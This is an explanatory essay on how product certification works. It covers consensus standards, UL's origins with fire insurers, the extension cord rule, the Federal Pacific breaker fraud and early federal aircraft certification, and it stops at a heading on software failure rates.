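# Product certification and machine safety, from electrical goods and aircraft to robots and AI

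## How standards, tests and certificates fit together

Product certification is a procedure in which an independent body checks a product against a written specification and states in writing that the product meets it. Manufacturers, insurers and governments have relied on it for more than a century, mainly because a buyer cannot tell by looking whether a cable will overheat or a wing will hold. The label on a toaster comes from this kind of procedure, and so does the certificate a manufacturer needs before an airline can carry passengers in a new airliner. Different people run the two systems, and the checks differ greatly in depth.

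The safety regimes for electrical goods, aircraft, microwave ovens, chainsaws and power presses (machines that stamp metal parts) were built from the same few parts: a standard, a way to test against it, and someone with enough leverage to make manufacturers take it seriously. Companies and governments are now using these parts to build regimes for robots and AI systems. How well each regime works depends on who writes the requirements, who checks that they are met, who pays the checker and what a manufacturer loses by failing.

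### Who writes a standard

A standard is a written specification that a product or process can be checked against. Some standards define terms or a method of measurement, while others set the level a product has to reach. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which instructs US federal agencies on using private standards, counts all of these as standards but excludes professional rules of conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A company's published list of principles is therefore not a standard in this sense.

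A single company or government department can write a standard alone. A consensus standard is the work of a committee of manufacturers, users, officials and experts who follow set voting rules. The US Office of Management and Budget expects this process to be open to anyone with an interest, balance those interests, handle objections fairly, allow appeals, and reach consensus, meaning "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

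The membership list in CSA Group's *Chain saws* (2015) shows how one standards committee balanced different interests. CSA Group is a private, not-for-profit Canadian body that writes standards and also tests and certifies products. Twenty committee members were listed under an interest category. Six came from manufacturers such as Stihl and Husqvarna. Six represented users, including a fire department, a union local and a forestry college. Four came from regulatory authorities, and the other four, including someone from a large retail chain, were classed as "general interest". The chair worked for a maker of saw chain, and Canadian government departments and four manufacturers supported the new edition with money or in kind. So the manufacturers could not outvote everyone else, but they knew the product best and had the strongest reason to attend. CSA Group runs the process but does not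 independently test what the committee agrees, and it cannot enforce the resulting standard.

Four other private bodies recur in this history:

- UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, began as a testing service for American fire insurers. Its non-profit side writes standards, and UL Solutions, a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, tests and certifies products.
- BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the United Kingdom's national standards body. It also sells certification, including the Kitemark.
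- ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, does not write American National Standards itself. According to the StandardsPortal *Glossary*, that work belongs to organisations that ANSI has accredited and that follow its procedural rules.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, with BSI and ANSI among its members. It publishes international standards and issues no certificates.

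### Design requirements and performance requirements

A design requirement specifies what the maker must build, while a performance requirement sets a measurable result and leaves the design to the maker. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a water pipe as an example. A design requirement might call for copper pipe of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes stainless steel pipe even if it would work well. A performance requirement might instead call for a pipe that withstands a stated pressure in a stated test, so the maker can use any material that passes.

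US policy favours performance requirements wherever they are feasible, because a design requirement tends to preserve the technology that the committee knew. But performance is harder to check than design. An inspector can measure a copper pipe in a minute, while checking its resistance to pressure takes a rig, a sample, an agreed procedure and some reason to believe that the rig reproduces what happens inside a house. A performance requirement therefore depends on a good test, which may be the hardest part to write for a new technology.

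### Declaring, testing and certifying

Conformity assessment means any procedure for showing that a product meets a standard. NIST calls the maker the first party, the buyer the second party, and a body independent of both a third party. Any of them can do the assessment.

In a self-declaration, the maker states on its own responsibility that its product meets the requirements, even if an outside laboratory did the testing. According to Carnahan and Phelps, this approach generally suits products whose failure would do little harm, or markets where the authorities can punish false declarations and pull bad products from sale. In certification, a third party signs instead of the maker. This adds impartiality in principle, but the maker usually pays the certifier and can often switch to another one.

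A test report, which people often mistake for a certificate, records how particular samples behaved in a laboratory. A certifier decides whether that evidence is good enough and, if so, vouches for the product, including units that have not been tested or even made. Certifiers of mass-produced goods therefore commonly add follow-up inspection, repeated checks that current production still matches the sample that passed. A certificate can also cover an organisation instead of a product. An auditor who certifies a firm's quality management under the ISO 9001 standard examines its procedures and records, so a certified firm may still make mediocre products.

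Accreditation, one level higher, is a formal check that a testing or certifying body is itself competent and independent. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (Hadfield, Arai and colleagues, 2024) lists the ANSI National Accreditation Board, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service as accreditors. Accreditors are at the top of this system. According to Carnahan and Phelps, they declare their own compliance with an ISO standard and also assess one another.

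The mark is the label that shows shoppers and inspectors the outcome. UL's contracts let the manufacturer apply the UL Mark and hold the manufacturer responsible for every product that carries it. Marks that look alike can rest on very different evidence. A UL Mark means that a third party has certified the product, whereas the CE mark on goods sold in Europe often means only that the manufacturer has declared that the product meets EU requirements.

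### One extension cord, from standard to withdrawn mark

In the United States, the standard for household extension cords is UL 817. The hazards are fire and electric shock. A wire too thin for its load heats up until the insulation sags, melts or cracks, and a cord that tears out of its plug can expose live metal. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that protects the public from unreasonable risks in consumer products, sets out the main requirements in its *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2015). The design requirements are that the conductors be copper and come in listed sizes, with built-in overcurrent protection for the two thinnest. The strain relief test is a performance requirement, so the maker can choose how to anchor the wire. A tester hangs a 30-pound weight (about 14 kg) from the cord for one minute, and the cord must not pull loose or stretch from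 its fitting.

A manufacturer that wants the UL Mark sends UL a sample, which engineers test and inspect. UL then issues a document describing the authorised construction, and every later check refers to it. UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for factories new to the system, describes the inspections that follow. At a new factory, an inspector examines the first production run, and the maker may not ship marked goods until the run passes. Later visits are normally unannounced, and there are usually at least four a year for electrical appliances and components. If the maker has to buy its labels through UL, the number of visits may depend on how many labels it uses.

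On each visit the inspector compares the goods on the line with the authorised construction, traces the components, and checks that the factory runs its required tests on calibrated equipment. UL Solutions may also retest samples from the factory or the open market. A maker that wants to change the plug moulding on marked cords must get the change accepted first. Without these controls, a factory could pass with a good sample and then switch to cheaper, lower-quality production without telling anyone.

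An inspector who finds a marked cord that does not comply writes a variation notice. The maker can then correct the cords, remove the mark or scrap them. UL (2014) also lets the maker request temporary acceptance of the altered design. It tells makers to look for the root cause but does not require a formal written plan. If problems continue, UL Solutions can withhold the mark, inspect more often at the applicant's expense and finally withdraw certification. Its powers come from its contract with the applicant, so it cannot fine anybody or order a recall.

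UL also has less control over marks outside the factories it visits. It has warned the public about extension cords from Ningbo Xuanhua Electric, a Chinese manufacturer that had permission to mark one type of cord but put the mark on another. The second type had a 30-amp plug feeding 20-amp outlets and failed the standard. Other sellers use the mark without going through certification. In December 2025, UL Solutions warned about carbon monoxide detectors sold through Amazon that carried its mark although it had never evaluated them (UL Solutions, 2025).

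The UL 817 standard probably made extension cords safer, but the figures don't prove it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission counted an average of 47.7 reported deaths a year from extension cord fires, burns and shocks in 1980–1986, and 17.6 in 2008–2014. It concluded that conformance with UL 817 "coincided with, and likely contributed to" the decline. By 1987 the standard covered all the features that the Commission later singled out, yet deaths still averaged 46.6 a year in 1987–1993 and fell substantially only afterwards. Old cords stay in use for years, so we would expect a delay if the standard worked. But homes also changed in other ways over those decades, and there is no comparison group of homes without UL 817.

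### How a voluntary standard gains force

A manufacturer can ignore a voluntary standard until somebody who controls something it needs refuses to go along.

An insurer may be the one that requires certification. A fire insurer can decline to cover a building full of uncertified equipment, or charge more to cover it, and American fire insurers founded UL for this sort of reason. Because insurers pay for losses when a standard fails, they have an unusually direct interest in whether it works.

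Large buyers and retailers have similar leverage. Amazon's *Thinking About Selling... Electronic Mobility (e-mobility) Devices* tells sellers of electric bikes and scooters to supply test reports from an accredited laboratory. A retailer can impose a rule like this overnight, without public consultation. But it collects only paperwork, and goods with a false mark can still reach its customers, as the carbon monoxide detectors did. Some retailers' demands also pass on legal requirements. After a federal law known as Reese's Law extended to products with button batteries, Amazon threatened to suppress listings for these products unless sellers proved compliance with the standard UL 4200A.

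Many American states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code, a privately written standard for installing wiring and equipment, as law. A local inspector then decides whether to approve a building's wiring and equipment, and a recognised certification mark makes approval much easier. If a certified product is modified after installation, the local authority judges whether the change is significant enough to need a fresh evaluation, according to IAEI Magazine's *UL Question Corner*.

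Finally, legislators or regulators can cite the standard in a binding rule. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The agency names a document and its edition, and the cited text binds people as though the agency had written it out in full. Under a policy that the Office of Management and Budget administers, federal agencies must use consensus standards instead of their own unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also uses private certification. It sets safety requirements for certain workplace products and, as Carnahan and Phelps describe, recognises and audits the private laboratories that certify them.

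The extension cord rule of 2015 shows that a law can come after most products already meet the standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that more than 90 per cent of cords on sale already complied with UL 817. The statute allowed this type of rule only where compliance was already substantial, the standard had proved effective and an inspector could readily observe the features in question. The rule declared any cord lacking one of the listed features a substantial hazard, so officials could turn it away at the border or order the seller to repair it, replace it or refund the buyer. It did not make certification compulsory, but it was a real change for the minority of sellers whom no insurer or retailer had pressed to comply.

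Incorporation has two awkward consequences. The law stays tied to the cited edition even when the committee revises the standard, so the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to review such references every three to five years. The standard's text also remains private property. Anyone who wanted to read the requirements behind the cord rule could buy UL 817 from UL or inspect a copy at a government office.

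### Standards in court

American courts treat a standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done. An injured person can argue that the product failed to meet a standard, and this argument is strong because a committee that included the maker's competitors had already judged the precaution practical. A maker that complied can cite the standard in its defence, but the jury may still find the product defective.

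The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeal over barges lost in a storm while under tow. The tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires. Similarly, under the Consumer Product Safety Act, complying with a CPSC rule does not by itself defeat an injured person's claim. Liability therefore gives makers a reason to meet the standard and some reason to go beyond it.

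### Regulators that certify

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency better known for regulating medicines, also regulates radiation from electronic products and limits how much radiation a microwave oven may leak. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation. It writes binding safety rules, approves aircraft designs against them and can ground aircraft already in service.

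The FAA is a government regulator, not an independent standards body. The introductory guide *Learn the Basics* lists government as a separate role from maker, buyer and third party. The FAA still belongs in the comparison because it does the same work as a private certifier, from written requirements through testing to a certificate and checks on production. In the FAA's case, every step has the force of law. The FAA also shares the private certifier's main difficulty, which is that the people who best understand a new aircraft work for the company that wants the certificate. The FAA authorises some of them to make findings on its behalf.

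## How fire insurers created Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers nearly refused to insure the 1893 Chicago World's Fair. Its buildings had facades of plaster and jute, a fibre that burns easily, and miles of new electrical wiring ran beneath them. Much of Chicago had burned down in 1871. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, describes how the insurers' doubts led the fair's director to strengthen the fire brigade, the water supply and the inspections. The insurers also brought in William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer in his twenties who worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers.

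Merrill followed the fire patrols around the site and examined the wiring, exhibits and alarms, and the insurers went ahead with the policies. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says the fair had no major electrical fire, while Popular Electronics' *Behind the U.L. Label* (1955) says fires from the lamps and wiring were commonplace. Both could be right if the fires were small. The fair gave Merrill a reputation and contacts, but it didn't show how many fires inspection had prevented.

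The Boston insurers had already turned down Merrill's proposal for a testing laboratory, but in Chicago two regional insurers' associations agreed to support one. It opened in 1894 above a fire patrol station, in a room that also served as a hayloft for the patrol's horses, with about $350 of equipment, one helper and a clerk. The first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that it would not burn but did soak up water, which made it unsuitable as electrical insulation. UL and other fire-prevention bodies later helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, but their tests did not cover what its dust did to people's lungs.

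This local laboratory became a national one because of acetylene, a new lighting gas. Early acetylene generators tended to explode, and insurers' experts in different cities issued conflicting reports on them, so the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, concentrated the testing in Chicago. The laboratory was incorporated as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901.

### Why the insurers wanted accurate tests

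Insurers need to estimate hazards accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. Brearley (1923), in *A Symbol of Safety*, put the stock companies' fire cover at about $80 billion and wrote that the insurers had set up UL for "pure self-interest". UL held the copyright on the book, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat, but this explanation is hardly flattering and it makes sense.

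Insurers wanted accurate tests to help them price fire risk, but they also had a reason to prevent fires. Although they could make money on a dangerous building if the premium was high enough, ordinary premiums did not cover the loss of a whole district. The Boston fire of 1872 destroyed 776 buildings and caused $73.5 million in damage, and fires on that scale could bankrupt insurers.

Governments did little about the problem. The historian Scott Knowles, whom Underwriters Laboratories quotes at length, argues that Americans of the time had "relatively low expectations of strong government action toward public safety". City officials also lacked the technical knowledge to stand up to developers. The insurers had money at stake and could pay for the expertise.

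### From a sample test to a label

By about 1916 UL had a settled procedure. A manufacturer applied and described its product, and UL said how many samples to send. UL's engineers then tried to reproduce everything that might happen to the product in use, including careless handling. They operated one batch of switches 6,000 times. Testing took a month on average, and about half of the products passed.

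UL's engineers were not always as detached as UL implied. Brearley describes them suggesting improvements to manufacturers before and during the tests, although the authorised history says they took pride in not acting as consultants on failed products. One manufacturer was so pleased with the engineers' help that he gave four of them a thousand-dollar watch each. They handed the watches to UL's president, who made the manufacturer take them back.

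A council of outside experts reviewed the engineers' findings. Many members were prominent insurance men, and UL required that they have no business interest in the result. If the council agreed, UL added the product to a published list that insurers and buyers could consult. The first list appeared in 1898, according to Wernick's company history, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

UL published its first standard in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors and shutters, which were made of wood covered with metal. It often tested products for years before publishing a standard for them. In *Setting Safety Standards*, an independent study of public and private safety rules, Cheit (1990) found that UL had certified woodstoves for more than 25 years using an in-house document that outsiders generally could not see.

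UL listed a product after testing samples, so it also needed a way to check later production. The oldest method was re-examination, in which UL tested the product again at least once a year. The label service, which combined factory inspection with a label on each item, was much more thorough. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 speech in which Merrill said the service began nine years earlier. Wernick also gives 1905, when UL issued its first label for a fire extinguisher. UL's own histories give 1906 and link the labels to Chicago's Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903, which killed 602 people after the theatre's primitive extinguishers failed to put out a burning curtain.

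To start the label service at a factory, UL wrote a handbook of checks for the factory's product and gave the manufacturer a copy. An inspector checked the first production lot against the handbook before UL released any labels. After that, inspectors visited regularly and made some surprise inspections. UL's current system for extension cords works in much the same way.

Merrill told his audience in 1914 that a test of one sample was "of itself, insufficient". By then UL was inspecting about 1,000 factories, and 60 per cent of its work took place outside its laboratories. In some industries it collected products that had been in use for months or years, retested them and compared the results between manufacturers. Merrill thought these checks helped manufacturers because competitors could no longer force them to cut quality. The number of labels rose from about 40 million in 1913 to 50 million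 a month in 1922.

Brearley describes a manufacturer with 12 plants in the label service that thought UL's visits were unnecessary because its own rules were stricter. UL's inspectors found that some plants were ignoring those rules and that none of the company's own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing all the problems took three years. The story is plausible, but nobody can check it because Brearley does not name the company.

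### Who paid, and what kept the tests strict

UL moved gradually from insurers' money to manufacturers' fees. In 1912 the president of the National Board told its annual meeting that the insurers had paid for UL's buildings and equipment and took no rent or dividends, and that manufacturers were paying roughly their share of the cost of the work (Building Code Resource Library, *Fire Protection History Part 49.00*). UL dates its financial split from the insurers to 1917, while Wernick's account implies 1916. UL became legally independent in 1936. Popular Electronics still described the National Board as UL's sponsor in 1955, although manufacturers' fees then covered all the work.

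Both UL and the insurers had reasons to separate. Merrill wanted outsiders to see UL as independent, and the insurers were worried about lawsuits from manufacturers. These suits could be quite technical. The Online Books Page's *More about Underwriters' Laboratories* lists a 1916 report by the federal Bureau of Standards that compared the fire hazard of the Economy Fuse company's refillable fuse with that of approved fuses, for a case the company had brought.

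A laboratory paid by manufacturers has a temptation to be lenient. UL reduced it by charging for the test whether or not the product passed. But UL also charged for labels, which only products that passed needed, so it still had some financial interest in passing them.

UL's market position probably did more to keep it strict. Manufacturers paid for the label because insurers, inspectors and buyers trusted it, so UL would have destroyed its own business by granting it too easily. For many products, no other laboratory's approval counted for as much, so a manufacturer that disliked UL's result couldn't simply take its product to a competitor with easier tests. Cheit found that UL officials privately admitted to having a monopoly in many product areas.

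Fees seem to have had more influence on which hazards UL tested for. Cheit studied UL 1482, the woodstove standard. Parts of it were demanding, but many of its figures were educated guesses. To test a glass door, engineers swung a two-inch steel ball at it from an angle that one of them said "seemed about right". The standard had no test for creosote, a tarry residue that builds up in chimneys and catches fire, even though creosote caused about 60 per cent of woodstove fires.

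UL said it had no way to test for creosote, though another laboratory was already doing so as a consulting service. A UL engineer told Cheit that UL would add a test if the industry asked for one and paid for it, but no insurer was paying. Money was only one reason UL had no test. Its staff also regarded creosote as a problem of use and maintenance, and Cheit thought a test might have invited liability suits.

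### How the mark became hard to avoid

For decades, some products sold well without UL's approval. Electric irons became popular after 1912, and people kept buying them even though early models often started fires. UL held to its standard and did not list an iron until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed.

The mark had more effect on buyers who worked in the trade. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, electrical dealers bid $10 per hundred for a case of sockets after the auctioneer assured them the goods were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to sell the case again, and the highest bid was $4.

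Electrical and building codes added legal force to UL's certification where states and cities adopted them. UL had close ties with the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the National Electrical Code, and Merrill served as the association's secretary-treasurer and then its president. Under a 1914 agreement, UL alone judged whether devices were suitable, and UL, the association and the insurers' National Board cooperated on installation rules. Building codes commonly required certification by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory such as Underwriters Labs", in Cheit's wording, and officials did not always accept certification from other laboratories.

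Retailers such as J. C. Penney put private safety standards into their purchase orders, and some insurers charged manufacturers more for product liability cover if they used a laboratory other than UL. By the 1980s every television set and microwave oven on the market had a UL listing. But in the mid-1970s only scattered local rules required woodstoves to be certified, and independent laboratories had certified no more than 10 to 25 per cent of them. UL had the same reputation in both markets, so outside pressure probably explains most of the difference.

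Some governments now require certification outright. In 2023 New York City's council passed a law that bans the sale or rental of powered mobility devices, such as electric bikes, in the city unless an accredited laboratory has certified them to UL standards (Brady, *129 Years*).

### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

The case of Federal Pacific Electric is hard to reconcile with Cheit's description of UL as "remarkably free of scandals". The company made Stab-Lok circuit breakers for American homes. A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit is overloaded, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL's calibration tests check that the breaker carries its rated current and trips within a set time at higher currents.

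Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific in 1979 and told the Consumer Product Safety Commission the following year that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. Reliance later said in a financial filing, reproduced in InspectAPedia's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, that "improper and deceptive practices were employed for many years" to obtain UL listings. InspectAPedia's *Hazardous FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breakers and Panels 2024* reports that a New Jersey court found the company had committed fraud in testing and labelling the breakers.

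The best available evidence of UL's response is thin. *Federal Pacific Electric Stab-Lok Historic Dates*, a timeline on an electricians' forum, cites a 1982 financial statement in which Reliance said the products had lost their UL listings at some point. Withdrawing a listing keeps the UL mark off new breakers but does not affect those already installed.

If the deception lasted for years, UL's follow-up system failed to stop it. Factory inspection depends partly on tests that the manufacturer runs. Inspectors who visit a few times a year can catch a plant that has stopped following the rules, as they did with Brearley's manufacturer, but it is much harder for them to catch staff who are trying to fool them.

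The federal investigation did not settle how dangerous the breakers were. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1983) confirmed that they failed certain UL calibration tests. Reliance argued that the failures created no hazard in homes, and the Commission had too little data to accept or reject this. It estimated that getting enough data would cost several million dollars of its $34 million annual budget, and closed the case. In 2011 it added a note to its 1983 announcement warning readers that it had never determined whether the breakers were safe.

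### OSHA opens the work to competitors

OSHA requires independent approval of many kinds of electrical equipment used at work. Its early rules called for approval by a nationally recognised testing laboratory and named UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with insurance origins, as examples. The rules gave other laboratories no clear way to qualify.

In 1988 OSHA issued a rule, 29 CFR 1910.7, that set the criteria any laboratory must meet to be a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory. The laboratory must have the staff, equipment and written procedures to test the products it covers. For products that require it, the laboratory must also inspect factory production and check that manufacturers are using its mark properly. It must have a procedure for handling complaints. It must also be completely independent of the employers who use the products it tests and of the companies that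 make or sell them, although manufacturers can still pay it for testing.

OSHA recognises each laboratory for particular test standards, many of which UL wrote. A manufacturer can therefore have a product certified to a UL standard by one of UL's competitors, such as the Canadian body CSA Group.

Competition between laboratories can reduce prices and waiting times, but it also lets manufacturers look for an easier examiner. This was already possible in the woodstove market before the OSHA rule. UL had only 28 per cent of that market in 1981, and its competitors also tested to UL 1482, but Cheit reports that government studies found some laboratories applied the standard far less strictly than others. OSHA's checks on the laboratories matter because a shared standard doesn't guarantee equally strict tests.

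### From non-profit laboratory to listed company

UL became a non-profit corporation in 1936, but in 1943 a federal court denied it a tax exemption, ruling that testing for public safety was a business, not a charity. Congress later restored the exemption.

UL set up a for-profit company, UL LLC, on 1 January 2012, according to doc.surf's *ul safety organization*. The non-profit side is now UL Research Institutes, which does safety research, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes the standards. UL Solutions, the testing and certification company, went public in April 2024. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares in that offering and kept voting control.

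The split partly separates the people who write the standards from those who sell the tests. But the standards body still had a large financial stake in the testing company after the offering, and stricter or more numerous standards can mean more testing work. Money from the testing company also pays for safety research. UL Solutions now has shareholders who expect profits, a pressure that Merrill's laboratory never faced.

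### Did certification reduce fires?

Nobody has good figures on how many fires UL prevented. Brearley claimed that its work saved thousands of lives a year but gave no calculation. National fire losses don't help much either. In 1922, when UL had been testing for 28 years, its vice-president Alvah Small called the country's fire losses "staggering, incessant and expanding" and put the previous year's at nearly $500 million. But by then the country also had far more property to burn and much more electrical equipment in use.

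There is better evidence that testing improved products. UL failed about half of what manufacturers submitted, and some makers of automatic sprinklers changed their designs after UL criticised them in its reports. This probably prevented some fires, but it is unclear how many, since manufacturers might have made some of the improvements anyway.

The best test would compare certified and uncertified versions of the same product. Woodstoves suited this comparison because both kinds were on sale for years and federal agencies had collected thousands of fire reports. But Cheit found that none of the databases recorded whether a stove was certified. Most studies attributed only a few per cent of woodstove fires to the stove itself and nearly all the rest to poor installation or maintenance. A UL spokesman took this as evidence that the standard worked. It might be, but a better design can prevent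 some of the fires that investigators blame on the owner.

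## Aircraft certification, from an insurers' register to a federal certificate

UL also tried to certify aircraft. After the First World War, American insurers had no sound way to price the risks of flying. They relied on pilots' statements about themselves, and many pilots overstated their flying hours or left out crashes. In 1920 the National Aircraft Underwriters Association asked UL for help. From July 1921 the association's members agreed to insure an aircraft against fire, theft, collision and similar losses only if UL had registered it.

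UL's *Safety Takes Flight* describes how UL checked pilots before registering them. A pilot had to give a full flying history, pass a medical examination and name two referees in the industry. Major "Shorty" Schroeder, a well-known former Army test pilot whom UL had hired, wrote to both referees. The registration lasted a year, and UL suspended it after any crash. Registering an aircraft was much easier. The owner supplied its details and paid $5, and the registration lasted for the life of the aircraft.

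Registration did not show that an aircraft was fit to fly, so UL began offering a separate airworthiness certificate in 1922. An engineer inspected the aircraft and filled in a 17-page report. The engineer then stayed on the ground for his own safety and watched the pilot fly the aircraft. The certificate was valid for 12 months.

Few people applied, although Schroeder had recruited 33 inspectors around the country. By 1925 UL had registered 47 pilots and 44 aircraft and had certified 11 aircraft as airworthy. The 47 pilots were equal to about 4 per cent of the estimated 1,200 civil pilots in the country in 1921.

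Few owners registered, most likely because insurance was UL's only leverage. An owner willing to fly uninsured needed nothing from UL, and no federal law required a certificate. Makers of electrical goods had to satisfy building inspectors and trade buyers as well as insurers, but aircraft owners faced no comparable pressure. Ignorance of the scheme doesn't explain the low numbers, because UL received plenty of letters from people who liked the idea. The insurers' agreement covered only registration, which may be why even fewer owners paid for an airworthiness inspection.

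### Why the industry wanted federal rules

UL published the first American rules for civilian flying in August 1921, but as a private laboratory it couldn't make pilots obey them. It also couldn't build the airports or mark out the airways that aviation needed.

Companies that hoped to make money from flying pressed the government to act on safety. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, industry leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action on safety. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a biography of the first federal aviation regulator, also credits commercial interests with pushing for safety standards. Self-interest would explain this, since a careful airline loses passengers when another company's badly built aircraft crashes, and it can't prevent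 those crashes by being more careful itself.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates, investigate accidents, and establish and maintain airways. A new Aeronautics Branch in the Commerce Department did most of this work. Its head was MacCracken, a lawyer and former Army pilot who had helped draft the Act.

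The Branch's first regulations took effect on 31 December 1926, after conferences with pilots, operators, manufacturers, the armed forces and the Post Office. Every aircraft in interstate or foreign commerce needed a licence and an identification number. Owners who didn't apply by 1 May 1927 faced a $500 fine, a kind of penalty that UL's scheme had never had.

### The first type certificate

A type certificate is the government's approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft built to that design. The first went to the Buhl Airster, a three-seat open biplane, on 29 March 1927, about two months after its maker applied.

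According to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*, the manufacturer submitted, under oath, drawings of the aircraft from three angles, descriptions of the engine, wings and fuselage, and an analysis of the stresses on the structure, signed by the engineer responsible. If the design met the requirements, the Branch inspected an aircraft to check that it matched the papers exactly. Flight tests came last. In October 1927 the Branch added a handbook of minimum engineering standards, and from then on a company pilot flew the aircraft before a federal inspector did.

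To get some assurance about later production, the Branch also required the manufacturer to swear each quarter how many aircraft it had built under the certificate and that none departed from the approved design. Any change needed approval. UL's label service already had similar controls, but UL sent inspectors to the factory year-round, while the Branch relied on a sworn statement.

Type certification was optional at first, but a manufacturer without a type certificate had to put every aircraft through the same analysis and tests. Anyone who planned to build in quantity therefore had a strong reason to get one. The FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator* gives running totals of 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927, 47 a year later, 170 by June 1929 and 287 by 15 January 1930.

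The growth shows that manufacturers accepted certification once the law required it and the type certificate saved them work, but it isn't evidence that flying became safer. Aviation was expanding quickly in those years, so manufacturers would have produced more designs anyway.

### Three certificates for one airliner

The modern system uses three separate certificates, a division that the early regulations had begun to make. The type certificate approves the design. A production certificate approves the manufacturer's factory and quality system, so that it can build copies without the FAA examining each one from scratch. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

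Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the certification procedures, and Part 25 contains the safety standards that large passenger aircraft must meet (Sovero 2026, *Aircraft Certification*). The manufacturer does the analysis and testing. FAA engineers, or the manufacturer's own employees acting for the FAA, then decide whether the results show compliance.

Part 25 covers matters such as structural strength and handling, many of which a manufacturer can test directly, for example by loading a wing until it breaks. It is much harder to show that the electrical, hydraulic and control systems will not fail in some dangerous combination over decades of service.

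### Where one in a billion comes from

The main rule for these systems is section 25.1309. It requires that the likelihood of a failure fall as its consequences get worse. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives manufacturers guidance on the rule, attaches these approximate limits to the legal terms:

| Severity | Typical effect | Most that the rule allows | Average chance per flight hour |
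|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The last figure came from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Checking a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in no more than 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them. This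 allowed each type of failure no more than once per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

Two of the inputs were rough estimates, and the 100 was an assumption. An airliner with several hundred catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each and still exceed the original total. The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the safety record of aircraft designed this way acceptable. It also tells manufacturers that the figure is a guideline for judging designs, not a target for the accident rate, and that calculations should support engineering judgement instead of replacing it.

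Nobody could confirm the figure by test flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead have to estimate how often each component fails, usually from tests or past service, and then calculate how often a fatal combination of failures is likely to occur.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Suppose an aircraft has two separate channels for moving a control surface, and losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails on average once in 100,000 flight hours. On a one-hour flight that starts with both working, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the guideline.

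On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, so the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. That averages 1 in a billion per flight hour, so the design only just meets the guideline.

The result also depends on somebody noticing when one channel fails. If a failed backup gives no warning, the aircraft may fly for months on one channel. By the FAA's calculation, if the remaining channel fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the other has already failed must be no more than 1 in 10,000. The channels in this example would therefore need a check about every ten flight hours. The FAA prefers designs that detect such failures automatically, and accepts scheduled checks only where automatic detection isn't practical.

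All of this assumes that the channels fail independently. If one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both channels, such as a leak that soaks the wiring of both, the chance of losing both is at least 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100 million per flight hour. This is ten times worse than the guideline, even though 99.9 per cent of the failures are still independent. Adding a third channel would not reduce this risk if the same leak could disable it too.

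The FAA's list of possible shared causes includes local fires, lost power supplies, maintenance mistakes and a single sensor that feeds several systems. Section 25.1309 therefore also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic failure. Manufacturers can't normally avoid this requirement by calculating that the single failure is very rare. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) already told them to assume that any single element would fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". The current guidance treats a group of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

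The FAA doesn't think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew error. A manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. That assumption proved wrong in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Why software has no failure rate

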